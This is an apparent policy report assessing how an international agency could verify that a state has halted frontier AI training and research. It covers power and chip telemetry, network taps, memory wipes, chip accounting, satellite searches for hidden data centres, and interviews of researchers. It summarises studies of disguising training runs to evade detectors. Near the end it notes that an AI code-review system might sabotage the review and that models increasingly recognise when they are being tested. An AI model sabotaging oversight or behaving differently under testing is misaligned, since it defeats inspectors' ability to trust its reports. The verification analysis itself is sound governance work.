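*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a building's power supply is enough to detect this rhythm. On simulated data with at least two meter readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes. It also raised a false alarm in 1% of the five-minute periods without a large training run. A day has 288 such periods, so an honest data centre would set off about three false alarms a day. Combining the readings over a whole day cut false alarms to about one day in a thousand.

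They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked well was sharply varying how much work the chips did in each step. In its strongest form, this hid the training in 73% of five-minute periods, but after a day of readings they still caught 87% of the runs. The disguise also made learning less efficient. In a trial, a small language model needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

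Kimpson and colleagues conclude that hiding a training run takes a lot of extra computing, but it may not take enough to reassure an agency certifying a halt. The extra computing would lengthen a run of 10^24 FLOP on the 10,000 chips from a little over two days to about four and a half, and a government that badly wanted the model would surely accept that delay. Longer observation would hardly help, because 25 of the 26 simulated runs that escaped detection for a day would probably have escaped it indefinitely. Escape also depended on how long each training step took, so an operator who knew the detection method could choose a step length that gave a better-than-average chance of escaping.

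The simulation may be wrong, because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre to check it against. Some permitted work, such as processing documents in bulk, may have a rhythm like that of training and cause false alarms. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm. The agency would then need a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

Tests on real hardware have so far taken place much closer to the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. From five seconds of data, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on AI models that were new to it. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed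 the training by 28% to 69%. Software trained on the other disguises, but not the one being tested, detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth, which mixed small model updates with ordinary inference, in 48% to 88% of cases, and in at least 98% after they added a rule designed for it.

These results are good, but they come from one chip. Installing probes on 10,000 chips would be a major project, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that someone from the agency would have to monitor them continuously.

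### Network taps and bandwidth limits

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Taps on every cable leading out of a group of servers would let the agency check everything the servers exchanged with the outside world, but this would expose trade secrets and private conversations. In Cankaya's design, the agency therefore receives only hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and any later change to the data would produce a different code. The operator stores the data, and the agency can demand that computers in a sealed room at the site examine randomly chosen parts of it.

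The tap has to satisfy two governments that each suspect the other of tampering with it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device in which processors from both sides check each other's results. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* suggests measuring how much of the data leaving the servers can be explained by permitted work. Reducing the unexplained portion leaves less room to smuggle out the results of secret work. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use ordinary taps, but these more elaborate systems are still designs.

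Taps at the edge of a group of servers reveal little about a training run that stays inside it. To monitor training, the agency would have to tap the much faster links between the chips, or draw the boundary around the whole cluster. Data might also bypass the taps, for example as radio signals or along power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes metal enclosures, filters and surprise inspections to prevent this. The materials would cost an estimated 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the server racks. Nobody has yet built a prototype of the design, which allows for leaks so slow that copying out a model with 70 billion weights would take more than three years.

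A cheaper approach is to make training impractical. Chips training a model together constantly exchange corrections to its weights, whereas inference sends out mostly text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links within each group and very slow links between groups. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code.

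Each group could still train a model by itself. At half their rated speed, 128 H100s would reach the draft agreement's limit for post-training in 18 days and its limit for training in about six months. Methods for training over slow connections are also improving. A bandwidth limit therefore gives the agency more time to notice a violation, but it cannot show that no training is taking place.

### Re-running a sample of the declared work

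The operator could also log the model, input and output of every job. The agency would pick jobs at random and repeat them on computers that both sides trust. If the operator had recorded a training step as a conversation with a user, the repeated job would give a different output from the one in the log.

Rounding complicates this, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, and an operator could hide data in the differences. Cankaya thinks operators can avoid the problem by logging details such as the software version and how many requests a chip handled together. Cankaya has built a proof of concept that reproduces a small model's results exactly.

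By Cankaya's figures, if 300 random samples all match, the agency can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the log is false, however large the data centre. But the 10,000 chips at half speed would perform about 1.6×10^26 FLOP in a year, and 1% of that is more than the draft agreement allows for a training run. If the samples represent equal amounts of computing, the agency would need about 470 matches a year to be equally confident that any falsely logged computing is below that limit, and about 4,700 for the post-training limit.

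Even an accurate log covers only the work the operator chose to record. To show that the chips did nothing else, the agency would have to add up the logged work and compare it with the most the chips could have done in that time. Chips seldom run at full speed, so a dishonest operator can claim the difference was idle time. Kimpson and colleagues note that total energy use puts only a weak limit on hidden computing, so the electricity bill does not settle the question.

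The computers that both sides trust do not exist yet either, and Scher and Thiergart call them "a tall order". Cryptographic proofs that a calculation was correct might eventually replace them, but such proofs are still slow to produce. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds to prove that one pass of a medium-sized language model over about three pages of text was correct.

### Memory wipes

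A secret training run has to store its unfinished weights somewhere, and a memory wipe would delete them. To wipe a server, the agency sends it a short random key, from which the server calculates enough data to fill its entire memory. The agency then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. The server can answer correctly only if it has stored the data, which leaves no room for anything else. All the servers in the group must be wiped at the same time, since the operator could otherwise move the weights from one machine to another.

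samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, a post for the engineering firm Amodo Design, reported tests of the method on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, and then on server hardware with an H200. Scaled up to one server unit of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, the results imply about 43 minutes for the working memory. Disks are much slower to fill, and including them could take more than 24 hours. Up to a gigabyte would escape the wipe, because the server needs some software to carry it out.

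Wiping is more useful when combined with a bandwidth limit. If all 10,000 chips could work together, the agency would have to wipe them at least every two days to prevent a run of 10^24 FLOP, and wiping would take up much of the data centre's time. If the bandwidth limit restricted them to groups of 128, a wipe every two weeks would keep each group below the draft agreement's limits for both training and post-training. Smaller runs would still be possible, though those above 10^22 FLOP need approval. The agency would also have to check every file the operator loaded after a wipe, in case the operator reloaded the unfinished weights along with the permitted models.

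### Reports signed by the chip

Readings from the chips could also help show that training has stopped. Nvidia's chips already measure their own power use, temperature and memory traffic. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected such readings once a second from nine models of chip, and could tell from them with 98.2% accuracy whether a chip was being used to train AI. They also disguised training in 20 ways. Their software detected almost all the disguised runs that used several chips at once. It did worst against attackers who had studied how it worked, detecting between 43% and 87% of runs when they used a trick it had not encountered before.

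Its false alarms may be a bigger problem for certification. About 3% of the readings from other work looked like training. If that rate held for 10,000 chips doing only inference, around 300 would appear to be training at any moment, and an agency that required zero alarms would never clear the site. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator can adjust the threshold, though reducing false alarms would mean missing more training.

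This assumes the readings are genuine. An operator who controls the software could invent them, or replay old ones from a day of permitted work. To prevent this, each chip would sign its reports with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the agency would check the signature. A chip could also sign replies to messages from servers around the world, and the time the replies took to arrive would show roughly where the chip was. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the key could fake the location.

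The operator or the agency may also distrust the chip if the other side's companies made it. Cankaya cites research showing that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with very simple devices. Cankaya therefore recommends giving much lower priority to building such electronics and having each side's equipment check the other's.

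Signed reports are also reliable only if the mathematics behind the signature is secure. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name the algorithms, so it is not publicly known whether chip signatures are affected. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The H100's identity key uses a different method, based on elliptic curves, so it may still be affected.

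If the weaknesses extended to that method, someone who knew how to exploit them might be able to forge reports. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected, so designers could use those in future chips. Existing chips might be harder to repair, because the manufacturer builds the identity key permanently into the hardware. The weaknesses would not affect an inspector's count of the chips in a building.

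### Which methods are ready

The methods that an agency could use today are mostly the ones that involve people in the building.

| Method | State in December 2026 | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, power cuts, seals and cameras | Usable now | The state's consent, and a way to identify wreckage |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Usable now with little preparation | Evidence of how well they work |
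| Bandwidth limits | Existing technology with minor changes | Protection against training inside a group |
| Power meter for the building | Simulated | A test at a real data centre |
| Probe on a chip's power cable | Tested on one H200 | Tests on many chips and other models |
| Network taps | Ordinary taps on sale, secure versions only designed | A prototype that both sides could trust |
| Re-running declared work | Proof of concept | Computers that both sides trust |
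| Memory wipes | Small tests | A fast way to wipe disks |
| Signed chip reports | Detection software tested on nine chip models | Hardware that can resist a state |

Published estimates differ on how long the rest will take. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisory board, lists the amount of computing, its location and its split between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify "today or in the near future". This is reasonable for amount and location, but the split is much harder to establish if the operator is hostile, as the tests of disguised training show.

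In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. States would need to install special monitoring hardware in data centres and build at least one data centre that both sides had inspected, where computers could check confidential work without revealing it. The estimate rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid improvement in algorithms and efficient training across many small sites. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one device, a secure processor that would sit beside an existing chip and monitor it. They thought engineers could design and test a version in under two years, although they too expected most methods to need years of research.

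The 2026 experiments used single chips, small servers and simulations, so most of the five years of work that Harack and colleagues projected probably remains to be done. An agency that had to certify a halt before that work was finished could not safely rely on technical checks of running chips. It would have to ask the target state to keep its data centres switched off, perhaps for years, and the state would have to believe that the agency would eventually let it switch them back on.

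## Searching for computing that was never declared

After inspectors have sealed every chip in the target state's known data centres, the agency still has to find out whether the state has chips elsewhere. It can take the number of chips the state has acquired, subtract those that inspectors have seen, and ask the state to explain the rest. This might show that 4,000 chips are missing, but not where they are. To locate them, the agency has to search for the buildings that house them, using satellite images, electricity records, purchases and informants.

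### Counting chips from the factory onwards

Suppose sales records show that 14,000 H100s entered a country whose known data centre held 10,000. The state may have resold some of the other 4,000, scrapped some and lent some to universities. Any resale, scrapping or loan should have left records that inspectors can compare with those of the buyer, scrapyard or university.

Epoch AI publishes the closest thing to a public account of the world's AI chips. Its researchers estimate production from company earnings, analysts' figures and press reports (*AI Chip Sales*). They then use company disclosures and reports of large purchases to work out who owns the chips.

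In a July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some small known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

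The total has grown much larger since then. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of one chip family, Google's TPUs, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If the world's capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would rise from 20.2 million at the end of 2025 to more than 50 million by the end of 2026.

These public figures are much too imprecise to reveal a hidden project. Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges for chip sales span a factor of about two, and an error of 1% in a total of 20.2 million chips is 202,000 chips. The count also omits smaller manufacturers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says the figures for China exclude smuggled chips. It also says a manufacturer may record a sale when it delivers chips to a company that assembles servers, before they reach their final owner.

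A search for working data centres would also miss chips that have not yet been installed. Epoch AI estimates that customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation. The other 4 million would have been in warehouses, in transit or in unfinished buildings.

An agency with access to manufacturers' records could do much better, because it could follow serial numbers instead of inferring quantities from revenue. It would also need the total for one country, which is harder to establish than the world total because chips cross borders. Epoch AI has used customs records to estimate that 72% of AI computing since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Customs records can show that a shipment entered a country, but they seldom show which building it went to, and they omit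 smuggled chips.

### Locating the data centres

Epoch AI keeps a separate database of AI chip locations. Koopmanschap and Barten say it covers 15% of the world's chips. That figure appears to date from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* placed about 2.5 million of 15 million H100-equivalents at 13 American sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts coverage at 44% across 86 sites in September 2026, and its *Methodology* puts it at 46% by 3 December, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

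The database's coverage tripled in about a year while the total was growing quickly, so many data centres had probably been missing only because nobody had looked for them yet. Epoch AI's researchers find candidates through news reports, company announcements, social media and earlier databases, then confirm the details with permits and satellite images. Permits for backup diesel generators are especially useful because they often give the number of generators and the capacity of each.

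In satellite images, the researchers look for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse may be as big, but it has loading bays and lorries instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* applied similar methods to a data centre under construction in the United Arab Emirates and to xAI's Colossus in Memphis. It found that official timelines, permits and company publications did not always match the images. An agency could test a government's declarations in the same way.

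Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are in the United States, where companies announce their projects and local authorities publish permits. The same methods would find fewer sites in a country where this information wasn't public. Epoch AI also warns that it may miss many data centres below 100 MW, and that some large ones lack the usual signs. For example, a building of Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

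### How small a site a search can find

Koopmanschap and Barten assessed how well existing methods would detect hidden facilities of four sizes. Their results depend mostly on cooling equipment, which most clearly distinguishes a data centre from other buildings of its size.

| Facility size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | If nobody conceals it | If a state conceals it |
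|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Large external plant | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but inspectors could not rule it out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | Inspectors could not rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | No distinctive outward sign | No distinctive outward sign |

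A facility with 10,000 H100s could fit in about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of towers beside such a small building would look odd. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a supermarket. One with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, with cooling units like those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

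The limit of 10,000 chips is based on a single test. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that distinguishes data centres from other buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample therefore had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might be able to find sites with well under 10,000 chips.

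Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large data centres were in the sample. If there were only 20, a method that misses one in seven could still have found them all. They also do not give the rate of false alarms, which matters just as much. In a country with a million commercial buildings, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 10,000 false alarms. At 20 inspections a year, the most the draft agreement would normally require a member to accept, inspectors would need 500 years to check them all.

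Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one study, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities than public researchers can. But the draft agreement limits unmonitored sites to 16 H100s, and nobody has shown they can find sites nearly that small. Satellites can fairly reliably find sites with 10,000 H100s, about 600 times the limit, when nobody is hiding them.

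### Electricity records, sensors and informants

A data centre draws roughly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An electricity company that opened its records to the agency could therefore list the customers with large, steady demand. At 10 MW, the list would be fairly short, although it would include factories, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some with capacities of up to 500 MW.

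Smaller loads are much harder to pick out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kW. Cold stores, telephone exchanges and many other businesses also use about 100 kW around the clock. Electricity records would not show a site that generated its own power. The agency would also need the electricity company to cooperate, and that company may belong to the government under investigation.

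Other sensors are less useful for a search. Monitoring network traffic is unlikely to help much, because little of a training run's data travels over outside networks. Instruments that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions could help confirm what is in a building, even an underground one, but somebody has to place them nearby, so the agency would already need to suspect that building.

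Purchase records and people with inside knowledge can lead inspectors to a suspect site. If a government bought transformers and chillers for 14,000 chips but declared a data centre for 10,000, inspectors could ask where the extra equipment went. An engineer who worked at a secret site could give them its address. Smaller projects are harder to find this way because they need less equipment and fewer people know about them. The agency would have to combine several kinds of search, because a site that looks ordinary from above may still have an unusual electricity bill or a supplier who is willing to talk.

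### Data centres under the sea

The seabed is a less conventional place to search. Microsoft ran a small data centre there, off Orkney, from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company now operates commercial underwater data centres. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimated how well outsiders could detect a much larger facility, with 100,000 H100-equivalents drawing 150 to 200 MW.

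Satellites would seldom detect the facility by its heat. They can measure sea surface temperature, but it varies naturally by 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in relatively stable waters. Teague and colleagues calculate that the facility would warm calm water by about 0.7 °C, or as much as 2.4 °C in summer, which might be detectable. In most open coastal waters, the warming would be too small to distinguish from natural variation.

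Sound is slightly more promising, because electrical transformers hum at a constant pitch. Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone could detect this hum from 5 to 20 kilometres away. A country's territorial waters extend about 22 kilometres from its coast, so the microphones would usually have to be inside those waters. Wind farms, ships and pumping stations produce a similar hum, so inspectors would probably need sonar images of the seabed to identify the source. The agreement would have to give them the right to collect those images.

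The facility would be easiest to detect while it was being built. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a facility would need. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help identify those that stop broadcasting. Repairs might also attract attention. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Many common faults in large clusters need someone to clean or reconnect a component by hand, so ships would probably have to keep visiting the site.

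Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be less likely to hide a data centre on the seabed than on land, where construction attracts less notice and technicians can reach the machines. Their figures are rough calculations because nobody has built an underwater data centre on this scale.

Watching construction has the same advantage on land. Epoch AI uses free satellite images to work out when a site was cleared and when its roofs were finished, and these images remain available for years. An agency that arrived after a strike could therefore check images taken before the state had any reason to expect an inspection. This would not help if the state had put the chips in an existing building.

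### What the missing chips could do

If determined governments back the searches, Scher expects inspectors to find the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones. Scher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape detection, but stresses that nobody knows. Some would be chips that owners hid before the agreement began, and others might be gaming processors modified for AI.

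This range is 0.05% to 2.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count. Even at the upper end, inspectors would have to account for more than 97% of the world's AI computing, about twice the share that Epoch AI has located so far. Inspectors would have powers that Epoch AI lacks, but they would also be searching for chips that their owners wanted to keep hidden.

The danger from the missing chips depends on how long they would take to train a model. Suppose each chip is rated at 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that speed in practice. The training time in seconds is then the size of the run in FLOP divided by the product of 4×10^14 and the number of chips. The known data centre was assumed above to achieve 50% of its rated speed, so the times here are about a quarter longer.

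| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 FLOP, the draft's training limit | Time for 5×10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 5 months |
| 500,000 | 83 minutes | 29 days |

At the lower end of Scher's range, a hidden project could break the draft agreement's limit in three days but would need four years to repeat the training of Grok 4. At the upper end, it could repeat that training in a month. Newer models take more computation to train. Our World in Data's highest estimate so far is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4×10^26 FLOP, which would take 500,000 chips 54 days.

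Probably no one could hide 500,000 chips in one place. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, they would draw around 500 MW, close to the 636 MW capacity of the fifth-largest site in Epoch AI's database. A hidden stock of that size would almost certainly be scattered, which would make it harder to use for a single large training run, but it could still be used to break the draft's limit. If a state divided the chips equally among 500 buildings, the 1,000 chips in each building could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP on their own in 29 days.

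How well the agency has to search therefore depends on the limit negotiators set. The strict limits in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach the highest limit, so an agency that could find every larger site would have years to find this one too. A limit of 10^24 would require the agency to find clusters of 100 chips within months, which no published method can do. The drafters chose the low limit because they expect smaller training runs to become dangerous, but the agency couldn't verify that nobody had exceeded it. It could more honestly certify that it had found no hidden facility above a stated size.

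### Whether time favours the inspectors

Supporters of a halt expect hidden stocks of chips to become less of a problem over time. Their strongest argument is that few companies can make AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies supply the high-bandwidth memory these processors need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the processors' finest features. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration would let inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If inspectors could not do this, governments could halt production. Inspectors would then need to search thoroughly for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

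This is persuasive for the next few years, because Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible today. But it depends on China's cooperation, because Chinese companies also design and make AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia using Huawei's chips has the computing capacity of about 100,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre. If the target state had never joined the agreement, its earlier purchases would also have gone unmonitored, so the agency would have to begin its search after the strike.

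Hidden chips also wear out, and a state under these controls could not easily replace them. Scher gives this as a reason to expect the number of unmonitored chips to fall, but knows of no good estimate of how fast. If a tenth failed each year, about 5,900 of 10,000 chips would still work after five years. Those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in five days, so failures would do little to keep a state within the draft's limit. Failures would matter more for a run the size of Grok 4's, which would take years and need most of the chips to keep working.

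Informants are the remaining reason for optimism, because a project's engineers and suppliers have more chances to talk the longer it stays secret. But a few people could run a container with 100 chips, and a government could choose them for their loyalty.

Koopmanschap and Barten identify two trends that would make undeclared computing harder for inspectors to find. One is distributed training, in which chips at separate sites train the same model over slow connections. If it becomes efficient, a state could spread 10,000 chips across 100 buildings, none of which would look unusual from above. Intelligence agencies might detect the sites exchanging data over outside networks, but better methods reduce the amount of data the sites need to exchange.

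The other trend is that algorithms are improving. If they kept improving threefold each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, then in a little under six years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that matched Grok 4. The 10,000 chips that would now need four years to train such a model could then do it in three days, and 100 chips could do it in under ten months. A ban on research into better training methods could slow this progress considerably, but only if governments could also verify that the research had stopped.

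## Checking that research has stopped and that copied models are not in use

Even if inspectors have sealed every chip they could find in the target state, its researchers can still develop ways to train a model with less computing power, and anyone who kept a copy of the banned model's weights can still run it. A few unmonitored chips may be enough for the research or for running the model.

The draft agreement therefore restricts research as well as computing. Article VIII covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. A division of the agency sorts this research into controlled work, which states must monitor, and banned work, which they must prevent. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. The division can change these categories at any time,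 so a certificate that research had stopped would need to specify which version of them it used.

### How many chips research needs

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computing used in experiments for 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, based on the paper that introduced each innovation. A cap of eight H100s, half of what the draft would allow at an unmonitored site, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. The transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, came from a 2017 paper whose experiments ran on one machine with eight much older chips. Sixteen H100s at half their rated speed could repeat all the training in that paper in about 84 minutes.

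These figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scale. Research is also using more computing every year. Barnett calculates that if the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would take hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, though researchers with fewer chips would probably learn to use them more carefully.

Evidence also suggests that some advances show their full benefit only in large training runs. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that gain by training small models with and without the main improvements. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested.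 Most of the rest seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run. To reach a modest standard, the transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the design it replaced, and 29 times less to reach a higher standard. The researchers estimate that its advantage was about 350-fold in the large runs of 2023.

A hidden team with few chips would get little benefit from methods suited to large runs, and might not recognise a good one. This is encouraging for inspectors, but it depends on extrapolating from small experiments to runs thousands of times larger. Few chips can also be enough to recognise a good method, since the transformer's inventors saw enough promise on eight chips to publish it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected to have ever more computing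 power. Under a lasting limit on chips, they would have good reason to look for methods suited to small runs.

### Three kinds of violator and 28 checks

In the paper on research restrictions, Scher considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project with good security and perhaps its own hidden data centre; an established developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, that generally obeys the law; and a rogue academic with few resources, who would progress slowly unless a new approach to AI turned out to need little computing. After protective action against a government, the agency would mostly worry about a secret state project.

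Scher lists 28 possible checks. Eight are meant to uncover secret projects, twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, five cover how declared chips are being used, and three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. The checks on declared organisations and chips would reveal little about a secret state project. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best for detecting one.

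### Whistleblowers and interviews

Article X of the draft agreement requires members to protect informants and their families from retaliation, and to offer them asylum and safe passage. It also prevents confidentiality contracts from stopping anyone from reporting a violation. The draft offers informants no money, although Scher and colleagues mention payment as an option that governments might see as bribing their citizens to defect. Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

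A lack of whistleblowers is good evidence that no secret project exists only if many people would have known about one. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it within the year is then 99% for a project with 500 staff, 63% with 100, and 10% with ten. A government can lower these chances by choosing loyal people and threatening their relatives.

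Interviews produce evidence sooner. The draft would have American and Chinese officials question people who used to do restricted research or who work in related fields. The researcher's own government may supervise the interview to prevent misconduct, but few people would reveal a state secret with their government in the room. If the United States or China had carried out the strike, researchers might also face questions from the country that bombed their workplace. Lie detectors would not solve this. The CIA and the National Security Agency require all their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable, and Scher would use them mainly to prompt further investigation.

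Written records may be more useful than testimony. Researchers write down ideas and experimental results because they need them later, so a search of their files and computers could show what a project did and when its work ended. To limit abuse of these searches, Scher suggests that each one require approval from an international judge appointed with the host country's consent.

### Auditors, code review and tests of models

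Resident auditors would work full time inside organisations that once did AI research, or whose present work is hard to tell apart from it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, describes a similar plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them the same kind of access as the company's own risk assessors. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the share of its research done by AI. Anthropic would be inviting these evaluators in, whereas a state that had just been bombed might do its best to mislead resident auditors.

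Auditors could not read everything a large laboratory writes, so in Scher's version of code review, an AI system screens all of an organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents, and reports only suspected violations to inspectors. This would protect trade secrets. But the agency would have to show that staff had submitted all their code, and that nobody had tricked the AI system. The system might also sabotage the review.

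Inspectors could also compare each training program that the draft still permits with known methods. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing research. A secret team with few chips may want to try its discovery on a large monitored cluster, where inspectors could find it. The team could avoid this check by training only on hidden chips.

The agency could also test the models. If a state can neither use more computing nor do new research, its models should stop improving, so an unexplained rise in their scores would suggest cheating. Scher treats such a rise only as a reason to investigate, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from the resources that went into it. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Steady scores prove even less, since the state may have a better model it has not shown the testers.

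To issue a certificate, the agency needs evidence about what has already happened. Many of these checks produce evidence only once they are in place, so they are better suited to monitoring after the certificate is issued.

| Check | Value for a one-off certificate | Value for continuing assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | High if staff can speak freely | Moderate if repeated |
| Searches of files and computers | High if the records survived | Useful after a new suspicion |
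| Whistleblower programme | Low at first, because informants need time | High for projects with many staff |
| Resident auditors | Low, because they arrive afterwards | High at declared organisations |
| AI code review | Moderate, for code the project left behind | High if staff submit all their code |
| Tests of models | Low, though they set a baseline | Moderate, as an alarm |

### How many people the agency would have to watch

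Estimates of how many researchers matter vary widely. Scher and colleagues quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing power to build a leading model. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The agency would have to watch millions or tens of millions of people if it included everyone with basic technical knowledge of AI.

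A group of 5,000 is small enough that twenty teams, each interviewing one person per working day, could see everyone in a year. A researcher's disappearance from public life would also be a clue. The earlier treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website would have let inspectors monitor researchers' "employment status and whereabouts", but the November draft mentions only employment status.

By late 2026, however, AI was doing much of the work. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at the company. By November, Claude was writing over 90% of new code, according to Linford (2026) in *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold*. Writing code is only part of research, but Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic also found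 its model "leads" 26% of its AI research and development.

People still lead or share most of that work, so interviews are still useful. But a secret project could manage with fewer people. If AI let the project with 500 staff shrink to 50, its chance of exposure within a year would fall from 99% to about 40%. The need for chips to run AI workers partly offsets this, because inspectors might find the building that houses the chips. Linford notes that Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at list prices, exceeded its payroll in April. List prices probably overstate the real cost, but replacing a large research staff evidently takes a lot of computing.

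The draft agreement concentrates on training because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could advance superintelligence much just by running. That is harder to believe of a model that leads a quarter of a major developer's research. The agency would have to check what people were asking permitted models to do, and it could do so only on chips it already monitored.

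### Copies of a finished model

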